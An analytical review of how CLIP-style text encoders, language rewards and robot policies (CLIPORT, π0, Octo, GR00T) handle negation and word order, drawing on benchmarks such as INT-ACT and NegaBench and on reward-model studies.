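*MrSteve* (2024) adds a memory of past scenes to STEVE-1 and needs two prompts for a single task. To collect logs, the agent searches its memory with "near tree" and then acts on "cut a tree". It needs both because MineCLIP scores a video higher when the text describes what the agent is doing in it, and an agent that has only walked past a tree has no memory of cutting one. The developers wrote these pairs by hand and suggest that a language model could write them instead.

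## What happens when the similarity score is the reward?

An agent rewarded by similarity learns to produce the views the encoder scores highest. If the encoder ignores "not", those views show what the instruction forbids. In tests of reward scores, recordings of an agent carrying out an instruction still score high after "do not" is added to the start of the instruction. This suggests that agents would learn the forbidden behaviour, but nobody appears to have trained one with such a reward on a negated instruction.

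### How CLIP works as a reward

Rocamonde and colleagues first used the plain cosine similarity between the camera image and the task sentence as the reward. The agent receives this reward at every step, so it gets the highest total by reaching a high-scoring view early and staying there.

They also tried a refinement called goal-baseline regularisation. It uses a second sentence that describes the scene in its default state, such as "a humanoid robot" when the goal is "a humanoid robot kneeling". Let **g** and **d** be the text vectors of the goal and the default, and **s** the image vector, all scaled to length 1. Let L be the line through **d** and **g**. The reward is

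$$R(\mathbf s)=1-\tfrac12\,\big\|\alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\,\mathbf s+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf s-\mathbf g\big\|^2$$

where $\mathrm{proj}_L\,\mathbf s$ is the point on the line closest to **s**. With α = 0, the formula reduces to plain cosine similarity. With α = 1, only the image's position along the line counts, which removes differences that have nothing to do with kneeling, such as the background. Most values in between gave better rewards than either extreme.

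Without this refinement, a simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses. One of the researchers watched 100 trials per pose and counted a success if the robot held the pose at least half the time. The success rate was 100% for kneeling, sitting in a lotus position, standing up, raising the arms and doing the splits. It was 64% for hands on hips, and 0% for crossed arms and for standing on one leg. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the robot's round feet may prevent it from balancing on one leg.

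Larger CLIP models gave better rewards. The robot learned to kneel only with the largest of four models, and its success rate with the other three was 0%. Rocamonde and colleagues expect future models to remove most of the current limitations. That is doubtful for limitations in grammar, since larger CLIP models have improved little on swapped objects and not at all on NegBench's negated captions. The kneeling task doesn't test grammar either, because a bag of words is enough to interpret "a humanoid robot kneeling".

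### What "do not touch the blue block" would reward

Suppose an arm with a camera on its wrist is working at the table with the red block, the bowl and the blue block, and its instructions go through the encoder that only adds up word vectors. The vectors for "block", "blue", "red", "not" and "touch" are k, b, r, n and t. "Touch the blue block" becomes t + b + k, and "do not touch the blue block" becomes t + b + k + n. An image vector is the sum of the vectors for what the camera shows, including t if the gripper is touching something.

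| What the camera shows | Reward for "touch the blue block" | Reward for "do not touch the blue block" |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper touching the blue block | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Gripper above the blue block | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Gripper touching the red block | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Gripper above the red block | 0.41 | 0.35 |

The word "not" multiplies every reward by the same factor, about 0.87. Scaling all rewards by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour earns the most, so the instructions with and without "not" train the same policy. The arm learns to touch the blue block and stay in contact with it. An untrained arm would do less harm, since it would touch the block only by accident.

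CLIP's text encoder does not simply add up word vectors, so the change that "not" makes to the text vector could alter this ranking. But even with a better encoder, the reward would depend only on the current view. Once the gripper has let go of the blue block, the view may look the same as if the gripper had never touched it, so the agent would lose reward only for the few frames that show the contact.

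### How reward scores respond to altered instructions

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested trained reward models for this fault in three games. Crafter is a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which rewards are rare. The third is a MiniGrid task in which the agent walks through rooms and has to touch certain objects in a set order.

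The agent receives a written walkthrough one sentence at a time, such as "climb down the middle ladder". Two reward models score its progress. Pixl2R compares the sentence with the latest frame, and ELLM- compares it with a series of frames. Both use CLIP. Huang and colleagues trained it further on 80,000 pairs of recorded play and instructions from Crafter and MiniGrid, and about 300 from Montezuma's Revenge.

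They then took pairs that matched and altered them in several ways:

- They negated the instruction with "do not" or "avoid".
- They joined two subtasks and swapped their order, either in the text or in the recording.
- They joined two subtasks and deleted one from the text or the recording.
- They ran the recording backwards.

The altered pairs still scored high in all three games. Huang and colleagues show the scores only in charts, without exact figures for how far "do not" lowered them. One of the alterations is a questionable test. If the recording shows both subtasks and the text asks only for the first, the agent has arguably done what the text asks, and a high score is correct.

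The result for "do not" doesn't have that problem. It fits the affirmation bias that NegBench found with photographs and extends the finding to the scores an agent would receive as reward. It is also notable because Huang and colleagues trained the models with similar altered pairs as hard negatives, though they don't say whether these included negated instructions.

The same reward models looked much better on unaltered test pairs. The table gives their precision, the share of pairs scoring above the reward threshold that were true matches, and their accuracy, the share of all pairs classified correctly.

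| Game | Reward model | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | ELLM- | 98% | 95% |
| Crafter | Pixl2R | 98% | 90% |
| MiniGrid | ELLM- | 73% | 92% |
| MiniGrid | Pixl2R | 70% | 91% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | ELLM- | 88% | 96% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Pixl2R | 83% | 91% |

The precision figures may be too high. The paper also reports an F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of matching pairs that the model recognises). For ELLM- in Crafter, the reported precision and recall imply an F1 of 0.98, but the table gives 0.85. The other rows have similar gaps.

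### What false rewards do to learning

Huang and colleagues next trained agents with these rewards and compared them with an agent rewarded only for reaching unfamiliar views (an exploration bonus). The scores below combine success rates on all the subtasks in a game.

| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter | Average difference from exploration bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 | −28% |
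| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 | |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 | −49% |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 | −41% |

The deficits behind these averages varied widely by game. Pixl2R's was 18% in Montezuma's Revenge and 78% in MiniGrid. Both language rewards also did worse than no added reward in every game. The differences were small in Montezuma's Revenge, but in MiniGrid and Crafter the language reward harmed performance.

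Huang and colleagues blame false positives, which are rewards for behaviour that doesn't fulfil the instruction. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, agents collected rewards for falling off cliffs. High precision on test pairs does little to prevent this, because those pairs come from expert play, and an agent that is still learning gets into many situations that an expert never does.

To separate false positives from other faults, they replaced CLIP with simulated reward models that read the agent's position directly from Montezuma's Revenge. The agents had to get through three rooms and leave by a particular door. All the agents in this table also received a different type of exploration bonus from the one above. Learning speed is the area under the curve of total reward, so a higher number means the agent earned more reward sooner.

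| Simulated language reward | Learning speed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Correct | 0.608 | 100% |
| Small extra rewards near each target | 0.183 | 73% |
| Rewards subtasks in any order | 0.051 | 17% |

An agent with no language reward is an extreme case of false negatives, because it misses every reward it should have received. It still did far better than the two agents with false positives. In another test, Huang and colleagues either removed some correct rewards or added small false ones across part of the map. Adding false rewards did more damage.

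The last row is the most relevant to word order. That agent kept trying to carry out the final instruction, "walk left to the door", even though it needed a key to open the door. However, the simulation overstates the effect that CLIP's insensitivity to order would have, because it made rewards for the whole walkthrough available at once. Pixl2R and ELLM- score one sentence at a time, so they can only confuse the order of steps within a sentence.

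The paper also offers a theoretical argument. It treats the language reward as an estimate h(s) of the future reward available from state s. The error that this estimate adds to the agent's performance is at most a constant times

$$\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1}(\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big)\Big]+\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

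Here V* is the best future reward available, Ṽ* is the best available when the language reward is included, and β and γ reduce the weight of later steps. The first sum covers states that a perfect policy π* would visit, and it grows when the estimate is too low. The second covers states that the agent's policy π visits, and it grows when the estimate is too high. Training draws the agent towards states with high estimates, so overestimates can compound.

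This explains how false positives could do runaway damage, but doesn't prove they are always worse. Estimates that are too low also raise the bound, and a higher bound doesn't necessarily mean slower learning, so the simulated rewards are better evidence.

### A more cautious reward

Huang and colleagues propose a reward called BIMI (Binary Mutual Information), which pays out less often. For an instruction l and a stretch of play τ, it is

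$$r(\tau,l)=\max\big(\mathbf 1[\,p(l\mid\tau)\ge\hat q\,]-p(l),\;0\big)$$

p(l | τ) is the similarity score, and the bracket equals 1 if that score reaches the threshold $\hat q$ and 0 otherwise. The threshold is set so that about 90% of known correct pairs pass. The agent receives the reward once and then moves on to the next sentence. p(l) is the share of time steps at which the instruction passed the threshold in the previous training round. If "climb the ladder" passed at 80% of steps, its reward falls from 1 to 0.2, because a signal that appears so often is probably unreliable.

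BIMI raised scores by an average of 67% with Pixl2R and 22% with ELLM-. Nearly all of the gain came from MiniGrid, where Pixl2R's score tripled from 12.4 to 37.5. Scores in Crafter fell by 15% and 12%. Agents there have to repeat actions such as drinking water to survive, and BIMI reduces the reward for anything that happens often.

Even with BIMI, neither language reward matched the exploration bonus in any of the three games. Combining BIMI with the bonus worked better. In Montezuma's Revenge, the combination scored 0.267 with Pixl2R and 0.279 with ELLM-, compared with 0.174 for the bonus alone. In MiniGrid it did about as well as the bonus alone, and in Crafter it still did much worse.

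BIMI would probably not help with a prohibition. If touching the blue block scores above the threshold for "do not touch the blue block", the agent still gets a reward for touching it. If the scorer handled the negation correctly, the agent would satisfy the instruction at almost every step just by keeping away from the block, so p(l) would be close to 1 and the reward close to 0.

### Has anyone trained an agent on a negated instruction?

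Huang and colleagues tested "do not" only on the reward models, so the learning losses don't show how much negation harms learning. They describe no agent trained on a negated instruction, and the walkthrough sentences they print from Montezuma's Revenge contain no negation.

The losses also have causes unrelated to grammar. In Crafter, the walkthrough leads the agent towards a diamond but doesn't cover what to do when zombies attack. In Montezuma's Revenge, following the walkthrough is slower than the best route. Even a simulated language reward that made no mistakes reached a learning speed of only 0.287 without an exploration bonus. The bonus alone reached 0.550, because exploring agents found they could jump straight to a rope.

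The closest case to training with negated text is in *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares a CLIP reward with its own method, in which a language model splits the task into subgoals that code can check. The agents had to find keys and open doors in MiniGrid. The goal sentences for the CLIP reward were affirmative, but its goal-baseline regularisation used a baseline sentence describing an agent that "has not picked up any key, and has not opened any door". With this reward, the agent made no progress on any of the tasks.

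A negated baseline could itself do harm, as the adding encoder shows. If the goal is "door open", α = 1 and the baseline is "door", a picture of an open door gets a reward of 1.00 and a picture of a closed door gets 0.71. With the baseline "door not open", the closed door gets 0.996, so opening it adds almost no reward. The goal and this baseline share all their content words, so the line between them runs mostly in the direction of "not", which matches nothing in either picture. The effect in the experiment would be weaker, because the baseline sentence also described the agent as "far from the goal". Creus Castanyer and colleagues report no comparison with a neutral baseline.

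They attribute the failure to CLIP's poor spatial reasoning and to the abstract look of MiniGrid, where the agent is a red triangle and a door is a coloured outline. Good evidence supports the second explanation. Rocamonde and colleagues' humanoid learned to kneel in 36% of trials with the simulator's original colours and in 91% with more realistic ones. They also couldn't train an agent to drive a car up a hill until they added realistic textures. If CLIP can barely recognise a MiniGrid door, the failure is weak evidence about how it encodes the instruction.

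Researchers still use CLIP rewards. In Reward-Zero, the 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues that adds CLIP similarity to a hand-written reward, the added part depends on

$$\Phi(s)=0.7\,\cos(\mathbf i_s,\mathbf t_g)-0.3\,\cos(\mathbf i_s,\mathbf i_0)$$

where $\mathbf i_s$ is the vector of the current image, $\mathbf t_g$ that of the goal sentence and $\mathbf i_0$ that of the first image in the episode. The second term, the penalty for resembling the starting state, suits a goal such as an open drawer. It would work against a prohibition, because the starting scene already complies with "do not touch the blue block" and the penalty pushes the agent to change it.

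All the goals in Zhang and colleagues' small benchmark are affirmative. One of them, "The red cube is stacked on the green cube", depends on word order, but every test frame came from a successful run. None showed the green cube on the red one, so a score that ignored word order would have done just as well on the test. The hand-written reward could hide the same fault during training, since it can favour the correct stack even if the CLIP score ignores word order.

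## What happens when a policy is trained on top of the embedding?

A trained policy can learn to use word order that a similarity score ignores, but only if ignoring it causes errors on the training data. The pick-and-place system *CLIPORT* scored 100 out of 100 at putting blocks of one colour into bowls of another. Its tests don't show whether it needed word order to do so, and none of its ten simulated tasks contains a negation.

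### How the sentence vector enters the network

*CLIPORT* chooses where a robot arm should pick something up and where it should put it down for each movement. One network scores every pixel of a top-down view as a place to pick. Two more networks compare 36 rotations of a crop around the chosen point with the whole scene to find where to place the object. All three learn by imitating demonstrations.

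Each network has a frozen CLIP image encoder followed by trainable layers, and a second branch that learns precise positions from colour and depth. Other trainable layers, written h here, shrink the sentence vector **g** to the size of the image features. The network then multiplies the two entry by entry at every location p:

$$\mathbf v'(p)=\mathbf v(p)\odot h(\mathbf g)$$

It does this at three successive layers. The designers chose multiplication because CLIP learns by comparing images and text through a dot product, which is the sum of these products.

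The policy doesn't have to add the products up with equal weights, however. If h is a matrix A and a later layer adds the entries with learned weights **w**, the result is

$$\sum_k w_k\,v_k(p)\,(A\mathbf g)_k=\mathbf v(p)^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}(\mathbf w)\,A\,\mathbf g$$

This has the same form as LABCLIP, the linear map that raised colour matching on simple shapes from 58% to 95%. In principle, the design can therefore recover which colour belongs to which object. For "put the yellow blocks in the red bowl", the pick network has to extract the blocks' colour from the vector, and the place networks have to extract the bowl's colour.

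Later policies use CLIP's text encoder in different ways. *RoboMP-DINOv2* scales CLIP's text vector to length 1, passes it through a small trainable network, and feeds the result to a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into a sequence of movements. The only training signal is the error in the predicted movements, so training rewards an accurate encoding of the sentence only when it reduces that error. *PRISM* uses CLIP's token vectors instead of the single text vector. *Modularity through Attention* (2022) also adjusts CLIP's language model while the policy trains.

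### Do the tasks require word order?

The table shows five of the ten simulated tasks in *CLIPORT*. Scores run from 0 to 100 and give partial credit, such as for packing three of five objects. The policy trained on all ten tasks, with 1,000 demonstrations of each. The comparison network did not receive the instruction and trained on one task at a time.

| Task | What the instruction specifies | No language, familiar colours | With language, familiar colours | With language, new colours |
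|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks in bowls | Colour of the blocks, colour of the bowl | 64.7 | 100 | 45.8 |
| Block pyramid | Which block goes where, step by step | 4.5 | 96.5 | 22.2 |
| Shapes in a kit | Which shape goes in which hole, such as "the middle square hole" | 29.6 | 52.4 | 25.4 |
| Rope | Which two corners to connect | 51.5 | 74.9 | |
| Pairs of boxes | Two colours of box to pack | 52.4 | 96.6 | 71.4 |

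Putting blocks in bowls tests word order only if the scene allows the colours to be swapped. "Put the yellow blocks in the red bowl" and "put the red blocks in the yellow bowl" contain the same words, and an unordered list of those words is enough if the scene contains no red blocks or no yellow bowl. The distractors have random colours, so some scenes probably did allow both readings, but the paper doesn't score those scenes separately. The network without language reached 64.7, so much of the answer must also have been clear from the scenes themselves.

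The pyramid is harder to guess, as the score of 4.5 without language shows. The picture may still help the policy choose which block to move, since blocks already in the pyramid should stay there.

The other tasks need word order even less. "Pack all the blue and yellow boxes in the brown box" means the same thing if blue and yellow are swapped. The rope task has only four instructions, including "front left tip to front right tip" and "front right tip to back right corner". No two of them use the same words the same number of times, so a bag-of-words representation is enough to distinguish all four.

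The policy's low score on the kit task, which involves spatial relations, fits its designers' statement that it struggles with complex relations between objects. They suspect that it can't infer a relation like "middle" from global features alone. But the task also requires placing unfamiliar shapes precisely, so the score doesn't show how much of the difficulty is linguistic.

Scores fell sharply on colours that were new to the policy, even though CLIP had seen words like "pink" in its own training. When the policy's training included those colours in the other nine tasks, its score on blocks in bowls rose from 45.8 to 75.7. The policy can therefore apply a colour learned from one kind of instruction to another, though not perfectly.

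### When ignoring word order fits the data equally well

Training can't favour a policy that uses word order if one that ignores it makes the same predictions on every demonstration. Let o be the scene, a the demonstrated action and b(ℓ) the unordered words of instruction ℓ. A policy that receives only o and b(ℓ) can fit all the demonstrations exactly if, for every pair i and j,

$$o_i=o_j\ \text{ and }\ b(\ell_i)=b(\ell_j)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad a_i=a_j$$

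To break this condition, the data must contain instructions that use the same words in different orders and require different actions, in scenes where both actions are possible. Because photographs never repeat exactly, a large network could still memorise which action goes with which image. In practice, the data need many such instructions in similar scenes to make memorising harder than using word order.

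The simulated bowl task probably supplies enough pairs of instructions with the colours swapped. Its seven familiar colours give 42 ordered pairs of different colours. If all pairs are equally common, each appears about 24 times in 1,000 demonstrations, so "yellow blocks, red bowl" and "red blocks, yellow bowl" both occur. A small set of real demonstrations may contain no such contrasts.

In *CLIPORT*, a policy trained on a real robot with five demonstrations of the bowl task learned a shortcut. The only demonstration with yellow blocks put them in a blue bowl, and the policy then had difficulty putting yellow blocks in any other bowl. It was ignoring the bowl's colour altogether, which is a broader fault than ignoring word order. Adding one or two examples in which blocks of one colour went into different bowls was enough to make it follow the instruction, as expected, because the shortcut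 gives the wrong action in those examples.

*DISC* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of shortcut in larger datasets. Octo, a robot policy that encodes instructions with the language model T5, was told to put a white bowl to the right of a plate. It went towards the microwave, which belonged to another task in a similar-looking scene. The paper's alternative uses one network to generate all the weights of a small policy from the instruction. The small policy never receives the instruction, so it can't learn one fixed response to each scene.

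This design stops the robot from ignoring the instruction entirely, but the weight-generating network could still ignore word order. Ren and colleagues tested it on a real table with three objects and three containers, all present in every trial. The robot put the right object in the right container in 86.4% of trials, compared with 78.5% for Octo. No object was also a container, and each of the nine instructions used a different set of words, so the robot didn't need word order to tell the tasks apart.

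The robot could still match a colour to the wrong noun. One task named a "green apple" and a "large red bowl", which together contain the words "red apple", and there was a red apple on the table. The robot succeeded in 53.3% of trials on that task, its lowest score. But it succeeded in 96.7% of trials on a task that named a "red apple" and a "small gray bowl", where it could similarly have confused the gray bowl with the red one. The paper doesn't report which object the robot picked when it failed, so these scores don't show that it mixed up colours.

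Khandelwal and colleagues' navigation agent learned little from a narrow set of instructions. It trained on the CLIP text vectors of eight object names and found those objects in 17.0% of test episodes, compared with 1.6% for random actions. With four new objects as goals, it succeeded in 8.1% of episodes, compared with 2.0% for random actions. Most of that advantage came from apples, which it found in 14.7% of episodes. It found house plants in 5.3%, compared with 4.7% for random actions. Every goal was a bare object name, so the agent had no reason to learn grammar and the tests didn't measure whether it had.

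Negation similarly requires training data that includes both "pick up the blue block" and "pick up the block that is not blue", in scenes with blocks of several colours. If "not" never occurs in training, nothing determines how the policy responds to it. *CLIPORT* reports that its policy, when given the made-up object name "dax", chose the object most familiar from training. A policy could likewise respond to "not" by doing what it did most often in training.

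The instruction "everything except the blue block" also requires stopping in time, but *CLIPORT* can't detect when a task is complete and keeps acting until a person stops it. Even if it picked up all the other blocks first, it might then pick up the blue one too.

### Why small differences are slow to learn

The right demonstrations may still not be enough if two instructions have nearly the same vector. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c, the distance between them is

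$$\|\mathbf u-\mathbf v\|=\sqrt{2-2c}$$

Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.98 are 0.2 apart, compared with 1.41 for vectors at right angles. For its actions to differ as much between the closer pair, the policy must react about seven times as strongly to each unit of change in the vector. The value 0.98 is only an illustration. *CLIPORT* reports no cosines between its instructions, so it's unclear how close its swapped pairs are.

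A simple case shows how this slows learning. Suppose the policy's output is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, **w**·**u** for one instruction and **w**·**v** for the other, and the correct outputs are a and b. Let **m** = (**u** + **v**)/2 be what the vectors share and **d** = (**u** − **v**)/2 half their difference. The squared error then splits into two parts:

$$\tfrac12\big[(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf u-a)^2+(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf v-b)^2\big]=\Big(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf m-\tfrac{a+b}{2}\Big)^2+\Big(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf d-\tfrac{a-b}{2}\Big)^2$$

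The first part is the error in the average of the two actions, and the second is the error in the difference between them. Gradient descent, the standard training method, reduces them at rates proportional to

$$\|\mathbf m\|^2=\frac{1+c}{2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|\mathbf d\|^2=\frac{1-c}{2}$$

If the embeddings of two instructions have a cosine similarity of c = 0.98, the two learning rates are 0.99 and 0.01, so the policy learns the average of the two correct actions 99 times faster than the difference between them. For a while, it will respond to both instructions with nearly the same compromise action. If the embeddings are at right angles, it learns the average and the difference equally fast.

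Small differences between embeddings slow a policy's learning but don't prevent it. Real policies have many layers, and common training methods adjust the step size for each weight, which can make up some of the lost speed. A network can also learn to subtract what all instructions share and magnify the rest. A frozen encoder always produces the same vector for the same sentence, so no random noise hides a small difference. Linear probes identified colours from CLIP's text vectors with 100% accuracy, which shows that some of these differences are easy to learn.

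Varied wording may be a bigger problem. Suppose changing "pick up" to "grab" moves the vector further than adding "not" does. A policy that learns to respond the same way to both verbs will tend to ignore "not" as well, unless the two changes move the vector in clearly different directions.

*Interactive Language* (2022) has some indirect evidence on this. Its robot normally uses a CLIP text encoder already adapted to robot instructions. Replacing it with the original encoder lowered success by only a few percent in simulation, where every instruction followed a fixed template. The developers saw a much stronger difference in behaviour on the real robot, where people chose their own words, and they suggest that the more varied language explains it. They didn't measure this difference or separate grammar from vocabulary.

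### Does replacing CLIP's text encoder help?

A policy can score higher with a different text encoder for reasons unrelated to grammar. In *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2026) changed the text encoder in a policy that receives a vector for every token. They trained it on 18 simulated kitchen tasks with 50 wordings of each instruction, and tested it with ten new wordings. They compared older language models, such as T5 and BERT, with newer ones, but didn't include CLIP's text encoder.

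| Language input | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 11.3% |
| A code number for the task | 37.4% |
| T5-base | 44.5% |
| BERT-base | 47.8% |
| mmBERT-base | 50.6% |
| Language model from Qwen3-VL | 54.3% |
| Gemma 2 | 55.0% |
| NeoBERT | 55.6% |

The second row is surprising because the code number identifies the task perfectly, yet every text encoder did better. Their advantage therefore can't come only from identifying the task more accurately. Perhaps sentence vectors help the policy share what it learns between similar tasks, or several tokens are easier to use than one code. Whatever the reason, a higher score on this kind of benchmark is weak evidence that an encoder handles grammar better. Sun and colleagues also state that they didn't test any combinations of instructions that were absent from training. They trained each version only once, so small differences between the language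 models may be due to chance.

Other comparisons change more than the text encoder. *CLIPORT* tests a version that replaces both CLIP encoders, using the language model DistilBERT for text and a network trained on ImageNet for images. This version scored 91.8 on putting blocks in bowls and the original scored 100, both trained on 1,000 demonstrations of each task. On sweeping a pile of blocks into one of two coloured squares, they scored 46.5 and 98.0. A network with no language input scored 48.4 on that task, so the DistilBERT version apparently made no use of the instruction. These results favour CLIP, but they don't separate the effect of its text encoder from that of its image encoder.

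*What Matters in Language Conditioned Robotic Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (2022) also changed both encoders in its CLIP version, and suggests that the simulated images were too unlike CLIP's training photographs. It found that, among text-only models, those trained to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing did significantly better than those trained only to fill in missing words. *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks* (2022) reports that adding trainable layers on top of CLIP's text vector made little difference.

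### An agent that learned "not" from scratch

In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) gave an agent the contrasts that the CLIP-based policies lacked. The agent moved around a simulated room containing two objects. When told to "find a box", it earned a reward for going to the box and looking at it. When told to "find not a box", it earned a reward for doing the same with the other object.

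The agent began with no knowledge of English. A small recurrent network processed the instruction word by word and passed its final state, a single vector, to the rest of the agent along with the camera features. Rewards trained the language network and the policy together, so training could change how the network encoded "not" whenever that encoding led the agent to the wrong object.

Hill and colleagues trained an agent on negated instructions for only some of the objects. The agent learned the names of the other objects from positive instructions, and they then tested it on negated instructions using those names. Guessing would score 50%.

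| Objects negated in training | Accuracy on those objects | Accuracy on newly negated objects |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

When trained with six objects, the agent mastered its training instructions but went to the forbidden object in more than half of the tests. Hill and colleagues suspect it had learned that "not a candle" meant the other training objects, rather than learning a rule that applies to any noun. When trained with 100 objects, it learned something closer to a rule, though it still chose wrongly in more than a fifth of the tests.

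Negation was unusually hard for this agent. It extended "lift" with near-perfect accuracy to objects it had never lifted, but it failed to generalise negation in the standard setup, so Hill and colleagues chose negation for the experiment.

The result shows that a single sentence vector can support negation when the encoder learns from the consequences of its mistakes. It doesn't show that training an encoder from scratch is better than starting from CLIP, because the experiment didn't include a pretrained encoder. The language was also simple, with one negation word, one sentence pattern and two objects to choose from.

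It is unknown how many negated objects a policy built on frozen CLIP vectors would need to learn negation. CLIP already represents thousands of nouns, which could reduce the number, but the policy can't change how the encoder represents "not". The packing tasks in *CLIPORT* use 56 household objects, so negating all of them would still provide less variety than the 100 objects with which Hill's agent reached 78%.

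## Do robots that read instructions with a language model follow "not" any better?

Robots that read instructions with a language model follow "not" reliably only if their training covers it. In one simulated test, the robot policy π0.5 carried out 93% of ordinary instructions but only 3% of those that excluded something. After training that included demonstrations of these instructions, it carried out 89% of them. A robot without a contrastive text encoder can therefore fail to follow "not", so the failure alone doesn't show that CLIP caused it.

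### What processes the text and what processes the image

Most of these robots run on vision-language-action models (VLAs). An image encoder turns the camera view into tokens, and a language model processes them together with the tokens of the instruction. In Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5, another network called the action expert uses the result to produce movements. The robot never compares one vector for the sentence with one vector for the image.

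VLAs aren't entirely free of contrastive training, however, because several of them take their image encoder from a CLIP-style model.

| Policy | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| π0 and π0.5 | Gemma, a language model | SigLIP |
| SpatialVLA | Gemma 2 | SigLIP |
| Magma | Llama 3, a language model | A network trained the way CLIP was |
| GR00T | Qwen, a language model | Not stated in the tests below |
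| Octo | T5 | A small network trained with the policy |

The image encoder processes only the picture, so it can't be the part that loses "not". It could still cause failures if it couldn't tell a red drink from a green one, but then the robot would also fail when asked for the green one.

Octo is a useful comparison because its text encoder, T5, was trained only on text. It is not a VLA in the strict sense, because it doesn't use a pretrained model to combine text and images.

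### A negation the robot can ignore

*From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces INT-ACT, a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Most are simple commands, such as putting a carrot on a plate. Four tasks add "not" or "don't" with an object unrelated to the task. Each policy attempted every task in 24 arrangements of the scene, with three random seeds. Besides task success, the benchmark records whether the gripper ever came within 5 cm of the right object, which Fang and colleagues treat as a sign of the robot's intention.

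By this measure, a version of π0 fine-tuned on BridgeV2, a large collection of robot demonstrations, reached the right object in 99.0% of trials on the original tasks and 71.9% on the negated ones. Magma fell from 96.5% to 79.2%. But each model's two averages cover different objects. When each negated task is compared with its own plain version, π0 lost 24 percentage points and Magma lost 17.

Most of π0's decline on negated instructions came from a single task. On the three negated tasks with a carrot, a spoon and a drinks can, it reached the right object 95% of the time, compared with 99% for the plain versions. On the task with a carton of orange juice, that rate fell from 88% to 3%, and in 78% of trials it moved something else.

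An orange on the table probably caused π0's failures on the negated juice task. INT-ACT also has a version of the task with the orange but no negation. In that version, π0 reached the juice in 1% of trials and moved something else in 78%, so it did just as badly without "not".

The same check is possible for all four tasks, because each has a version with extra objects and no negation. The table gives the share of trials in which the gripper reached the right object, averaged across tasks.

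| Policy | Plain instruction | Plain instruction, extra objects | Negated instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, fine-tuned | 96% | 74% | 72% |
| π0, with BridgeV2 as its only robot data | 91% | 78% | 80% |
| Magma | 97% | 78% | 79% |
| SpatialVLA | 100% | 73% | 72% |
| Octo Base | 55% | 50% | 31% |
| Octo Small | 40% | 46% | 29% |

The four VLAs scored at most about three points lower on the negated tasks than in the scenes with extra objects, while the two sizes of Octo scored 17 and 19 points lower. This comparison assumes that the negated tasks used similar scenes, which seems likely because mentioning an irrelevant object makes most sense when the object is there.

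Octo's drop in performance doesn't seem to come from misreading "not" either. Most of the drop came from the drinks can, which Octo Base reached in 67% of trials with the plain instruction and 8% with the negated one. It moved another object in only 3% of those trials, so it rarely went for a forbidden object. Its performance may have dropped simply because the sentence was unfamiliar.

Fang and colleagues conclude that VLAs don't fully preserve the linguistic ability of the pretrained models inside them. Their negation results only weakly support this, because the distractor objects account for most of the loss. Task success shows much the same pattern. π0 completed 47% of the plain tasks, 27% of the plain tasks with distractors added, and 22% of the negated tasks.

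The high scores also don't show that VLAs understand "not". When an instruction names the right object and then mentions an irrelevant one, a robot can ignore the second part and still succeed.

### An exclusion that decides what to do

In *TELL ROBOT WHAT NOT TO DO*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested negations that a robot must not ignore. Their benchmark, NegaBench, has ten simulated scenarios for a two-armed robot, two for each of five kinds of exclusion.

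| What the instruction excludes | Example | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| An object | "Place any food except the chips on the plate" | Place the fries or the hamburger |
| An attribute | "Pick up the drink that is not red" | Pick up the green drink |
| One end of a comparison | "Pick the cup but not the nearest one" | Pick up the farthest cup |
| A destination | "Pick up the tomato but do not place it into the box" | Put it on the plate |
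| Several things | "Pick up a dumbbell, not the red one and not the biggest one" | Pick up the small black one |

Each negated instruction has affirmative counterparts for the same scene, so the test distinguishes the ability to follow the exclusion from the ability to handle the objects. Each policy had 100 trials per instruction. A trial with a negated instruction succeeds only if the robot completes the task and respects the exclusion.

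Li and colleagues trained each policy on demonstrations of the affirmative instructions alone, and trained another copy on affirmative and negated demonstrations together.

| Policy | Training demonstrations | Affirmative instructions | Negated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Affirmative | 92.77% | 2.60% |
| π0.5 | Both | 91.41% | 88.60% |
| GR00T | Affirmative | 71.09% | 1.05% |
| GR00T | Both | 75.46% | 68.85% |
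| π0 | Affirmative | 68.20% | 15.40% |
| π0 | Both | 71.68% | 71.25% |

The scores on affirmative instructions show that clumsiness and poor vision are not the main cause of the failures with "not". A robot that picks up the green drink on request can see which drink is green and lift it.

After affirmative training, the policies did much worse than they would have by choosing at random. Most scenarios offer one allowed and one forbidden option, so a robot with π0.5's skill would succeed about 46% of the time by picking randomly. A score of 2.6% suggests that the policy usually did what the instruction excluded, which resembles the affirmation bias of CLIP-style encoders.

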